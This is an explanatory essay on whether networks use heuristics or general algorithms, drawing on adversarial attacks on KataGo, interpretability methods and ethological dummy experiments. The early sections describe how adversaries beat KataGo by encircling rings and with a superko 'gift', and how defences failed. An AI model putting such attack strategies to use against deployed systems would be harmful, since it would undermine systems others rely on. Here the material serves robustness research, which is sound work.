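# Telling heuristics from general algorithms inside AI models before adversarial inputs expose them

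## Why test scores cannot separate a heuristic from a general algorithm

A neural network can do well on a task by using a *heuristic*, a rule that relies on some feature of the input that usually accompanies the right answer. It can also do well by using a *general algorithm*, a procedure that reaches the right answer for every input of a stated kind. On everyday inputs the two can agree almost perfectly, because their answers differ only where the feature misleads. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computation inside trained networks, offers a way to find out which one a network uses before someone hunts for inputs that make it fail. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, faced the same problem much earlier, for instance in experiments on what makes a gull chick peck at its parent's bill. One of the clearest cases in AI comes from the board game Go.

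### The defeat of superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group, and a player captures a group by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and its search procedure uses the network to explore continuations. The usual measure of search is the *visit*, roughly one position explored.

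In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated that KataGo at 4,096 visits per move is much stronger than the best human players. They then trained a program, the *adversary*, to beat it using only games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but the attack did not use its internal weights. Their first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, and a hard-coded rule against early passing stopped it completely. Training against the repaired program produced a quite different adversary, which won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search reduced the adversary's win rate, but it still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power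 used to train KataGo.

According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, an amateur can replicate the winning strategy. The adversary forms a group of stones, KataGo surrounds that group, and the adversary then surrounds KataGo's surrounding stones, which by now form a closed ring. KataGo misses many opportunities to save the ring. For most of the game, its estimate of its own chance of winning stays above 99%, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

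The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet the adversary is otherwise a bad player that loses to amateurs. A playing-strength rating cannot represent this cycle, because it reduces a program's record against ordinary opponents to one number, and ordinary games seldom contain the rings of stones that the adversary exploits.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions with a ring already under construction. By May 2023, a new KataGo network lost none of 50 games against the original adversary, using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against that network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

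Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later KataGo networks from the same training run and tried two more defences. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's *convolutional* network, in which each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Newly trained adversaries beat the later networks and both defences.

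| Defended program | Attack | Adversary's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, final adversary of the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, separately trained adversary | 81% (4% at the higher search) | 512 (4,096) |
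| Vision transformer | ring | 78% | 65,536 |

These defences made attacks harder, and the 4% in the table shows that search can sometimes weaken an attack. But the adversaries still took little computing power to train. The separately trained one needed less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the program it beat. After each round of training, the defended network could handle the rings it had already faced, but it lost to rings of a different size or with a different arrangement of stones inside. Human players find all these versions about equally easy to defend against.

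Wu had earlier suspected the convolutional design. In a comment under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, he compared positions in which the surrounding stones linked back to themselves with positions in which they enclosed a group without closing the loop. Only the closed loops caused trouble, which isolates the relevant feature, but the vision transformer's defeat counts against his explanation of it. In a later discussion, under *Beyond the board*, he instead attributed the problem to limited experience. He argued that fights around closed loops vary enormously, that self-play rarely produces any of them, and that what the network learns from ordinary fights does not carry over well enough.

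Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer blocks and cut the probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, they measured this on 24 games that Wang and colleagues had supplied, and earlier defences had also resisted a fixed set of attacks.

Humans have since beaten KataGo in a more conventional way. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, became the first professional to win an official game against it, with a two-stone handicap in his favour (Cheon, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*). He had lost the opening game but won the match 2–1 (Kwon, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). A handicap match measures overall strength, so it cannot settle whether current networks still have the ring weakness.

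### Heuristics, general algorithms and memorisation

The "gift" attack in the table shows how a heuristic appears in a model's behaviour. KataGo gives away two stones in a shape where it would normally recapture safely, but here the recapture is illegal under the *superko* rule, which forbids recreating an earlier board position. Wu examined the network's raw outputs and found that its predictions in these positions are the same whether or not superko is in force. His best guess is that the network overgeneralises, because the shape is fairly common in real games and superko almost never matters there, so treating the shape as harmless nearly always gives the right result.

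The shape in that example is a *cue*, a feature of the input to which a heuristic responds. A heuristic works as long as its cue predicts the right answer, and it can be quite accurate. *Simple heuristics and rules of thumb* (Hutchinson and Gigerenzer, 2005), a review comparing heuristics studied in psychology with animals' rules of thumb studied in biology, describes an ant that measures a nest cavity in two visits. The ant lays a scent trail on the first visit and registers how often it crosses that trail on the second. Crossings become more frequent as the floor area shrinks, and a nest of half the area gave 1.96 times as many, close to the ideal of 2. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer object to calling any heuristic good or bad in itself, since its accuracy depends on the environment where it is used.

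A cue that fails under attack can reflect a real pattern rather than an accident of the training data. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, discusses image classifiers that mislabel pictures after changes too small for people to notice. He cites experiments in which Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers trained only on such altered images still did well on new natural ones. When the same group removed the fragile features from the training images, classifiers became harder to fool but less accurate. Training had picked up these features because they carried real information about the pictures' content.

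A general algorithm gives the right answer for every input in a stated domain. Schoolbook long addition is general for whole numbers of any length, while a circuit that adds two eight-bit numbers is general only for eight-bit numbers. The same procedure can therefore be a general algorithm on a narrow domain and a heuristic on a wider one. The difference is also one of degree, because a rule can work on half of a domain, all of it, or any portion in between.

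A system that *memorises*, rather than using a heuristic or a general algorithm, stores particular inputs with their answers and looks them up. Getting one input right does not help it with inputs it has not stored. If the domain is small enough to store whole, a complete table of answers will match a general algorithm on every question in the domain, but it will have no answers for questions outside it.

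### Comparing two-digit numbers

Suppose the task is to say which of two different two-digit numbers is larger. Consider a rule that compares the first digits, picks the number with the larger one, and guesses if they are equal. There are 90 two-digit numbers, which make 4,005 pairs. In 405 of the pairs, or 10.1%, the numbers share a first digit. The rule is right on all the others and on half of these, so its accuracy on random pairs is

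1 − ½ × 405/4,005 ≈ 94.9%.

Suppose a model picks the larger of two two-digit numbers by comparing their tens digits and guessing when those match. It has about a 35% chance of a perfect score on a test of 20 random pairs. But it is right only half the time on pairs such as 47 and 42, and an adversary will choose only pairs like these. If the guess follows a fixed pattern, such as always naming the first number, the adversary can make the model wrong every time by putting the smaller number first.

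A different system might compare the numbers correctly but garble 5% of its answers at random. It would score 95%, which no test of ordinary length could distinguish from 94.9%. An adversary could not raise its error rate by choosing the pairs, because it is equally likely to err on every pair.

The first-digit rule can be partly repaired. When the first digits tie, the repaired rule checks whether exactly one of the second digits is 5 or more, picks that number if so, and guesses otherwise. This removes more than half of the original errors and raises accuracy on random pairs to 97.8%, but the worst case stays the same. An adversary can switch from 47 and 42 to 43 and 42, where the rule still guesses and is right half the time. The Go defences had a similar result, with much more effort.

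*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested whether a language model could tell when a move in Go leaves a group in *atari*, meaning with exactly one liberty. The experiment used 1,000 matched pairs of positions and tested two moves in each pair. The first move did not produce atari in either position, and the model got both positions right in 91.8% of pairs. That score alone would have suggested that the model understood atari. The second move produced atari in one position but not the other. The model got both positions right in only 14.6% of pairs, and in 58.1% it answered "atari" both times. The paper's tentative interpretation is that the model detects local features of groups that are short of liberties but doesn't reliably determine whether exactly one liberty remains.

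### Identical choices from different mechanisms

The competing rules discussed so far give different answers on some inputs, so a well-chosen test could separate them. But Hutchinson and Gigerenzer point out that different mechanisms can produce identical choices, so choices can rule out some mechanisms but cannot by themselves identify the one that produced them.

The main example is a heuristic called Take The Best. To judge which of two cities is larger, it goes through yes-or-no cues in order of reliability (does the city have a university, does it have a team in the top football league) and stops at the first cue on which the cities differ. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method, instead gives every cue a weight and adds them all up. If the weights are 4, 2 and 1, each is larger than all the later ones together, so the first cue that differs always decides which city scores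 higher, even if the remaining cues all point the other way. The two procedures then choose the same city every time. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to observe how many cues a person looks up, and in what order.

Two-digit numbers have the same structure. A difference of one in the tens is worth 10, and the units can differ by at most 9. A person could compare first digits and use the second digits only to break ties, or could judge both numbers as whole quantities, and either method would be right on all 4,005 pairs. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer report that response times ruled out the first method as an account of how people compare the numbers. The time people take depends on the second digit even when the first digits differ, which should not happen if they look at the second digit only to break ties. The same finding also rules out the version that guesses on a tie, at least as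 a description of what people do.

Even when a model's answers on one kind of input are all right, the mechanism matters because it can give wrong answers on another kind. Given 9 and 10, the digit-by-digit procedure starts from the left, compares 9 with 1, and picks 9 as the larger number. Comparing the whole quantities gives the right answer. No number of tests on two-digit numbers would reveal this difference.

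The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a general form of this problem, which Buckner connects with adversarial examples. Call a thing "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue", but the two generalisations imply different colours for emeralds after that date. Choosing between them requires something other than past observations, and for emeralds it is hard to say what that could be. The choice is easier for a computing system, because it contains a mechanism that an investigator can examine.

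Hutchinson and Gigerenzer describe a short decision tree that predicted the bail decisions of London magistrates with about 88% accuracy, stopping at a single decisive cue. The magistrates said they weighed many considerations, as the law requires, and a rival model that used all the cues also predicted their decisions well. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer conclude that outcomes alone provide no convincing evidence of what information the magistrates considered.

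### What there is to examine inside a network

Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then revises these lists in a series of steps called *layers*. After the last layer, the model uses the result to predict the next token.

A transformer's layer has two main kinds of part. An *attention head* moves information between positions in the row. Given the question "Which is larger, 47 or 42?", a head might carry information about the two numbers to the position where the model has to answer. A *neuron* works at a single position. It multiplies the numbers there by a set of weights, adds up the products, and outputs a signal whose strength depends on the total. Training fixes the weights. *Activations* are the numbers that heads, neurons and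 other parts produce while processing an input, so they change with the input.

Convolutional networks such as KataGo's also have layers and activations, and Wang and colleagues used them to look for the ring weakness. They compared the network's activations on a position with a closed ring and on one where a single changed stone broke the ring. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few *channels*, each computing one feature across the whole board, differed strongly. The same channels had changed in a similar way in a version of KataGo trained on ring positions. These results suggest a likely location for the weakness but don't yet explain what those channels compute.

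A *probe* is a small separate program that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but the network may not use it. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) applied probes to language models trained to play a board game, and included boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce. The probes separated these boards from legal ones perfectly at every layer, but the models still played ordinary moves, just as they did on legal boards.

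Researchers have to interfere with a network to learn what information it uses. *Ablation* means switching off a part, often by holding it at its average value, and observing which abilities suffer. *Activation patching* is more selective. For a model that picks the larger of two numbers, an experimenter runs it on 47 and 42, then on 41 and 42, and then repeats the first run while overwriting one part's activations with those from the second. If the answer switches from the first number to the second, that part carries second-digit information that affects the answer. No part could have that effect in a model that only compared first digits. Researchers identify a *circuit*, the subset of a network's parts that carries out a given task, largely through interventions like these.

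A network can contain both a circuit for a general algorithm and a tendency that overrides it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined the chess program Leela by reading off the move favoured at each layer of its network. In some puzzles, the middle layers favoured the correct move, which the network had found by looking ahead, but the final output was a worse move. Altering the activations to weaken the network's learned bias towards safety restored the correct move in most of these puzzles.

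## How ethologists find the cue an animal responds to

A herring gull chick begs for food by pecking at its parent's bill, which is yellow with a red patch on the lower half, and the parent regurgitates a meal in response. The chick might recognise the parent as a whole bird, or it might peck at anything that has one or two of the right features. An observer cannot tell which by watching gull families, because a real parent has all of its features at once. In the 1930s and 1940s, the ethologists Niko Tinbergen and Konrad Lorenz and their colleagues developed a way to separate the features by offering animals artificial objects with only some of the real thing's features.

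### Releasers and fixed action patterns

A *releaser*, or *sign stimulus*, is a simple stimulus that sets off a whole piece of behaviour, such as an attack or an attempt to feed. Lorenz used "releaser" only for structures and movements that evolved as signals within a species, and Tinbergen (1948) did the same in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, but later writers often treat the two terms as synonyms.

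A *fixed action pattern* is a stereotyped sequence of movements that, once started, runs largely to its end without further prompting. The standard example is the greylag goose, which hooks its bill over an egg outside its nest and rolls it back in. If an experimenter takes the egg away halfway through, the goose usually keeps drawing its bill towards the nest.

A releaser is specific to a particular reaction, and the same object can supply different releasers for different reactions. A mother hen ignores a struggling chick she can see but not hear under a glass dome, yet she runs at once towards a distress call from behind a screen. Tinbergen long believed that grayling butterflies were colour-blind, because the males chase paper butterflies of any colour. He changed his mind when he found that, while feeding, they strongly preferred yellow and blue. The butterflies could see colour but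 did not use it in courtship.

In some behaviour, each step has its own releaser, the stimulus that triggers it. The bee-hunting wasp *Philanthus* hovers near any moving object about the size of a bee. It pounces only if the object smells of honeybee, and it stings only after a further stimulus, probably touch. Wasps therefore seize a stick that has picked up the scent of bees, but they don't sting it.

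### Experiments with dummies

A *dummy* is an artificial object that has some features of a natural stimulus but not others. In the simplest experiment, a researcher makes two dummies that differ in one feature, shows them to animals under the same conditions, and counts the responses.

Tinbergen did much of his work on the three-spined stickleback, a small fish. In spring the male's belly turns red, and he occupies a territory, builds a nest and drives off other males. Tinbergen's group made one series of models with red undersides and another with the silver and greenish-black colouring of females. Both series included dead sticklebacks as well as very simplified shapes. The researchers placed the models in more than 20 occupied territories, in irregular order and with pauses between tests. The owners attacked the red models much more intensely. When the researchers replaced a territory's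 owner with a model, a red one noticeably delayed the neighbouring male's invasion, while the others had hardly any effect. Females followed only red models.

Crude red shapes worked better than accurate models without red, so the exact form of the fish mattered little. The position of the colour mattered, because a model with a red back was much less effective than one with a red belly. A model held head down, like a threatening male, provoked fighting, but the same model held head up, like a female ready to spawn, could induce a male to lead it to his nest. A male raised alone reacted in the same way, so he cannot have learned these cues from other fish. However, Tinbergen gives no counts of attacks, and some later experimenters who repeated the territorial test did not find that red increased them.

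### Cues that add up

Male graylings chase dark models more often than white ones, fluttering models more often than gliding ones, and near models more often than distant ones. Tinbergen's group found that painting a white, gliding model dark increased chases as much as making it flutter did. The ethologist Alfred Seitz had found the same thing in a cichlid fish. Tinbergen translated Seitz's name for the principle as the *rule of heterogeneous summation*. Under this rule, different cues contribute to a single total, and the strength of the response depends on that total rather than on which cues produced it.

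A cue is easy to overlook when other factors can make up for its absence. Another stickleback researcher, Leiner, saw females mate under red light, which hides the male's colour, and concluded that the red belly had no function. Tinbergen compared this to concluding that herring gulls have a superfluous leg because he had watched a one-legged gull live successfully for years. Suppose that a female mates if the male's cues and her own readiness add up to at least 5, and that the red belly contributes 2, the courtship dance 3 and her readiness 3. The total is 8 with the red and 6 without it, so she mates either way. If her readiness is only 1, the totals are 6 and 4, so she mates only if she can see the red.

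He therefore recommended testing animals that were only moderately ready to respond, and weakening the other cues until the cue under study could determine whether the animal responded. An animal with a very strong drive responds to good and bad dummies alike. Even a successful dummy needs to be compared with the live animal. If the live animal draws a stronger response, the dummy still lacks some cue that the experimenter has not identified.

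How dummies are presented can also distort the result. A male stickleback remains easy to provoke for several minutes after a fight, so a weak dummy that follows a strong one gets too high a score. Presenting both at once avoids that problem, but one can still affect the response to the other. Tinbergen's group put female graylings together with normal males and males without scent organs, and the females accepted both kinds equally often. In some cases, though, a normal male had courted the female before a scentless one mated with her. When the researchers presented the two kinds in turn, the normal males did markedly better, although there were few tests.

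The most extensive work on summation concerned herring gulls' eggs. Gerard Baerends and R. H. Drent led a group that studied the gulls for twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974, according to Ruwet (1999), in *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*. Baerends decorated about two hundred dummy eggs, which he and his students took to a colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. Gulls roll stray eggs back into the nest, so the group offered them dummies in pairs and used this response to rank the dummies.

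Baerends and Drent published the results in a 1982 monograph. The gulls retrieved larger dummy eggs more readily, over a range from half to twice the normal length. They also had a weaker preference for eggs of normal size, which the group attributed to fear of the largest dummies. The gulls preferred green eggs, then brown, yellow, blue and red, even though brown is close to the most common colour of real eggs. They also preferred darker, smaller and more numerous speckles. When the group varied size, shape, colour and speckling together, the effects added up, so extra size could make up for an unattractive colour.

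The group could then combine the favoured features. When a dummy was green, densely speckled and 50% larger than a normal egg, gulls preferred it to real eggs. That makes it a *supernormal stimulus*, an artificial stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one. However, dummies painted to imitate real eggs drew a weaker response than real eggs did. By Tinbergen's test, this suggests that the gulls also used some feature the imitations lacked.

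Earlier experiments had suggested that colour hardly mattered. Tinbergen and a colleague found in 1937 that gulls sat equally readily on blue, yellow, black and white eggs, although they threw red objects out of the nest. A red egg of normal shape produced a conflict in which the gull repeatedly began to sit down but then pecked at the egg. Baerends may have got different results because he observed retrieval rather than sitting, or because pairs of eggs allow finer comparisons. *Baerends' eggs*, a University of Groningen museum page about the collection, reports that the gulls took little interest in colour or dots, which does not fit the monograph.

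### The red patch on the gull's bill

In 1937 Friedrich Goethe showed newly hatched chicks two stuffed gull heads. One kept its natural bill colours, and on the other he had painted the red patch yellow. Two chicks from a nest pecked 66 times at the head with the patch and 26 times at the other. Two chicks from an incubator also preferred the patch. Tinbergen considered this proof that the patch was a releaser, but he wanted tests with other colours, to learn whether only red would work, and with the patch at the base of the bill, to learn whether it also guided the chick's aim.

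He ran such an experiment in 1947, using cardboard heads with yellow bills and patches that varied in colour and position. In such tests, an experimenter typically holds a model in front of a chick for a set time, moves it slightly and counts the pecks. Chicks that have just eaten or are sleepy may not peck.

Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck published a longer series of experiments in 1950. They found that the shape and colour of the head made little difference, but the bill mattered a good deal. On grey bills, patches drew more pecks the more they contrasted with the bill, whether they were lighter or darker. Red had an effect beyond its contrast. A later experiment supports this. Herring gull chicks choosing between red and green, at four brightness levels each, picked red about three times in four, and the brightness of the red made no significant difference. The best-known dummy in gull chick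 research is a thin red rod with three white bands. Tinbergen and Perdeck found that chicks pecked at it more than at a realistic three-dimensional model of a herring gull's head.

The original data from the 1947 experiment did not show that chicks prefer a red patch to patches of other colours, although textbooks often cite the experiment as evidence for this. Tinbergen left his data sheets and models behind when he moved from Leiden University to Oxford, and they eventually reached Carel ten Cate, a biologist at Leiden. Machteld (2013), who did a doctorate under ten Cate, recalls that ten Cate noticed discrepancies between the sheets and the published figures. Ten Cate's 2009 essay, *Niko Tinbergen and the red patch on the herring gull's beak*, compares the data with Tinbergen's successive accounts.

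In 1948, Tinbergen reported in the Dutch magazine *De Levende Natuur* that the chicks had pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. He later blamed his procedure, because he had shown the red-patched model more often than any other, and he adjusted the data to compensate. Later still, he described an experiment he had never carried out, in which all the models appeared equally often. Ten Cate found that the accounts of when and how the experiment took place, and of what it found, moved further and further from the data. He discusses expectancy bias, the tendency to see the result one expects, as a possible reason. Tinbergen's *Zilvermeeuwennieuws*, an article from some time after 1953, also simplifies the result. It cites the 1948 article for the chicks' tendency to peck at red objects, although that article's figures showed more pecks at black.

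Students on ten Cate's course suggested repeating the experiment. Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, did so with replicas of the original models and two procedures:

| Procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| Red-patched model shown more often than the others, as in 1947 | Red was not the most preferred colour |
| All models shown equally often, as Tinbergen later described | Red was the most preferred; the other models kept their order |

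When the chicks saw the red-patched model more often than the others, they lost more interest in it. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose that a chick gives a red patch 10 pecks and a black patch 8 on first sight, and one peck fewer each time it sees the same patch again. If the experimenter shows red eight times and black twice, red averages 6.5 pecks and black 7.5. If the experimenter shows each twice, red averages 9.5 and black 7.5. Showing each patch equally often removes the artefact, and recording the pecks in order makes the decline visible.

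Tinbergen's explanation was therefore right, and ten Cate and colleagues found that his corrected data matched theirs reasonably well. But he could not have known he was right without running the second experiment, because a large enough adjustment would have hidden any real preference the chicks had for black.

Public accounts also simplified the re-examination. *Taking science on faith* (2009) quotes a *Nature* news report, headlined "Classical behavioural studies flawed", that compared the original work to an anecdote that grew with each telling. Acronym Required's blog post *Gulled?* (2009) concluded that the replication had confirmed Tinbergen's theories, but did not mention that red had again failed to rank first under the original procedure.

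### The digger wasp's forty repetitions

A digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket, brings it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she goes inside, then comes out and drags it in. In 1879 the French naturalist Henri Fabre reported that when he moved the cricket a few inches away while the wasp was inside, she fetched it back to the entrance and went down alone again. She repeated this forty times, until Fabre gave up. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous as evidence that apparently intelligent behaviour can be blindly mechanical.

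Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, went back to Fabre's text and found that it also described a second colony of the same species. There the first wasp repeated the routine two or three times and then dragged the cricket straight in, and her neighbours did likewise, some sooner than others. The next day, in a different locality, Fabre found wasps that fell for the trick every time. Later researchers ran the test on several species, with results that Keijzer also collected:

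| Experimenter | Wasps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, first colony | *Sphex flavipennis* | One wasp repeated the visit 40 times |
| Fabre, second colony | *Sphex flavipennis* | First wasp stopped after 2 or 3 trials |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham | One *Sphex ichneumonea*, on three days | Stopped after 4, 4 and 7 trials |
| Baerends | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repetitions |
| Walter Teschner | *Ammophila sabulosa* | At most 3 or 4 repetitions |
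| Jane Brockmann | 31 *Sphex ichneumoneus* | 12 repeated it in all 15 trials; 10 broke the routine |

Of Brockmann's other nine wasps, five gave up searching for the cricket and four did not finish for other reasons. Her wasps belonged to the same species as the Peckhams' (the spelling of its name varies), so an experimenter who tested only one wasp could easily have reached either conclusion. Forty trials on one wasp provide good evidence about that wasp but little about her species, or even about a colony a short distance away.

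The repeated visits may also be useful. Teschner observed that some wasps turn round inside the burrow so that they can come out head first and grasp the prey. For these wasps, the visit is part of getting the prey in, and they can skip it only if they learn to turn at the entrance. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey and re-entering the nest kept the prey from getting stuck in the tunnel. Calling the visit a useless inspection assumes that the wasp enters only to inspect the burrow.

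The experimenters' expectations shaped how they weighed their results. Fabre believed that God had created each species with its instincts, and he treated the wasps that changed their behaviour as a minority, without explaining why. The Peckhams were Darwinians and emphasised variation. Baerends and Teschner both recorded a maximum of 20 repetitions in the same species, but Baerends tended to stress how fixed the wasps' behaviour was, and Teschner how much it varied.

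Later accounts gradually dropped the mixed results. A popular biology book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells (1931) omitted Fabre's second colony but mentioned that the Peckhams' wasp had eventually dragged her prey straight in. In 1963 the engineer Dean Wooldridge, who probably took the story from that book, left out the Peckhams' result and also Fabre's name, which made the claim hard to check. Dennett and Hofstadter quoted Wooldridge. In 2003 Elton wrote that an experimenter could catch out "all Sphex wasps" in this way, although Brockmann had reported in 1985 that ten broke the routine.

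## Why exaggerated and misplaced cues defeat a rule of thumb

Experiments with dummies showed that gulls prefer an oversized green egg to a real one, and that their chicks prefer a thin red rod to a realistic head. Explaining these preferences requires a theory of how animals respond to unfamiliar stimuli. Psychologists developed one by training animals in the laboratory, where they could control each animal's experience.

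### Generalisation gradients and peak shift

An animal that has learned to respond to one stimulus also responds to similar ones. Plotting the strength of its response against some property of the stimulus, such as colour, gives a curve called a *generalisation gradient*. If the experimenter trains the animal only by rewarding responses to one colour, the curve usually peaks at that colour. If the experimenter also presents a nearby colour without reward, the peak often moves away from the unrewarded colour, to one the animal has never seen. Psychologists call this *peak shift*. *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, by Ghirlanda and Enquist, uses a classic experiment by Hanson as a test case. Pigeons in that experiment earned food for responding to light of 550 nanometres. The closer the unrewarded wavelength was to 550, the further the peak moved to the other side of 550.

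The traditional explanation, which goes back to Kenneth Spence in 1937, subtracts one curve from another. Reward creates a tendency to respond, strongest at the rewarded stimulus, and non-reward creates a tendency to hold back, strongest at the unrewarded one. Put the rewarded stimulus at 0 and the unrewarded one at 1, and suppose that the second tendency is half as strong as the first. The response to a stimulus at x is then

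R(x) = exp(−x²/2) − 0.5·exp(−(x − 1)²/2).

| Stimulus x | Tendency to respond | Tendency to hold back | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| −1 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| −0.3 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| 0 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 1 (unrewarded) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

The response peaks at about 0.74 near x = −0.3, a stimulus that never appeared in training. The first curve is almost flat near its top, so moving from 0 to −0.3 lowers the tendency to respond by only 0.04. The same move lowers the tendency to hold back by 0.09, because the second curve is steep there. Further out, the first curve falls too, and by −3 there is almost no response.

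Moving the unrewarded stimulus from 1 to 2 brings the peak back to about −0.11, in line with Hanson's pigeons. If both curves are a third as wide, they barely overlap, and the peak shifts by less than 0.01.

Subtraction may not be the right way to combine the curves. In *Olfactory experience shapes the evaluation of odour similarity in ants*, multiplying the two tendencies fitted the responses of ants trained on odours better than adding them. Multiplying would change little for the numbers above. If the second curve gives the probability of holding back, and the animal responds only when the first tendency is active and the second is not, the response peaks at about 0.75 near x = −0.35.

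### Peak shift in bumblebees

Strang and Muth (2023), in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, tested bumblebees on six colours, A to F, that ran from green to blue in roughly equal steps. The bees learned that colour C flowers held sugar water and colour F flowers held plain water. They then entered an arena with four flowers of each colour, none with sugar, and the researchers counted their first 20 visits.

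The bees visited B, which they had never encountered, about as often as the rewarded colour, C. This is a weak peak shift, since a stronger one would have led them to visit B more often than C. The formula above suggests that a stronger result was unlikely. With C at 0 and F at 1, B lies at −0.33, where the predicted response is 0.74, compared with 0.70 for C. If visits are proportional to the response, the difference is about 0.3 of a visit in 20, far too small to detect with 15 or 16 bees in each group. The formula's widths and weights are only illustrative, but they show that a real shift can be hard to detect.

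Bees that had trained on C alone spread their visits broadly and showed no peak shift, as the theory requires, although they had learned less well. In the third experiment, Strang and Muth rewarded D instead of C, which put the rewarded colour one step closer to F. The bees strongly preferred D and showed no shift, whereas a smaller distance had increased the shift in Hanson's pigeons. Strang and Muth suggest that the harder discrimination narrowed both curves until they no longer overlapped. The formula allows for this, but they had said beforehand that moving the colours closer could increase or reduce the shift. The theory can fit either result until someone measures the curves' widths independently.

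The curve also depended on the bee's recent experience. Some bees in the first experiment received a drop of strong sugar solution just before the test. They visited D, a colour between the two trained ones, more often than the other bees did and tended to visit B less.

### Why simple networks show the same biases

In *Artificial neural networks as models of stimulus control*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (1998) trained small layered networks on tasks that experimenters had given to animals. On new stimuli, the networks showed the same generalisation, peak shift and effects of stimulus intensity as the animals. *How training and testing histories affect generalization* reported a stronger test, in which a simple network reproduced three findings that it had not been designed to explain. Two of these were how peak shift changes when an animal learns with hardly any errors and when testing continues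 without reward.

Franks and Ruxton (2008), in *How robust are neural network models of stimulus generalization?*, varied the structure and training of a simple network and found that some settings distorted its generalisation curves. A bias that appears under only one arbitrary setting is therefore poor evidence about animals.

*The Geometry of Stimulus Control* offers a simpler account of where the biases come from. Ghirlanda and Enquist represent each stimulus as a list of numbers, one for the activity of each receptor cell in the sense organ. To find the *overlap* of two stimuli, they multiply the two activities of each receptor and add up the products. The response to a new stimulus s then depends on its overlap with the rewarded stimulus, minus its overlap with the unrewarded one:

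s·s₊ − s·s₋ = s·(s₊ − s₋).

The right-hand side describes a single artificial neuron whose weights are the differences between the two training patterns. This neuron gives its largest output to stimuli that exaggerate those differences, so nobody has to build in a preference for exaggeration.

How far the preference extends depends on how the change in stimulus affects the sense organ. Changing the wavelength of light makes some receptors respond more and others less. A distant colour activates almost none of the receptors that the rewarded colour did, so the response curve rises to a peak and falls again. Changing the intensity of a stimulus changes how strongly the same receptors respond. Suppose a single receptor's activity is 2 for the rewarded sound and 1 for the unrewarded one. The response to a sound with activity s is then 2s − s = s, which grows as the sound gets louder. If the quieter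 sound earned the reward, the response is s − 2s = −s, which grows as the sound gets quieter. When rats were trained to tell noise of 78 decibels from noise of 87 decibels, their responses increased from the unrewarded level towards the rewarded one and beyond it, whether the rewarded noise was the louder or the quieter one.

*A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviewed experiments on insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, and found the same two patterns in learned and inherited responses. When stimuli differed by rearrangement, the response to the best new stimulus was not much stronger than the response to the familiar one. When they differed in intensity, it could be much stronger. The review found no difference in principle between peak shift and the response to supernormal stimuli. On this view, a gull might prefer an unnatural egg colour because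 it has to distinguish its eggs from the nest around them, with the nest as the unrewarded stimulus. A similar explanation might cover ringed plovers, which preferred dummies with black speckles on white to their own brown-speckled eggs. Ghirlanda and Enquist treat that explanation as provisional because the experimenters didn't try dummies with other degrees of contrast.

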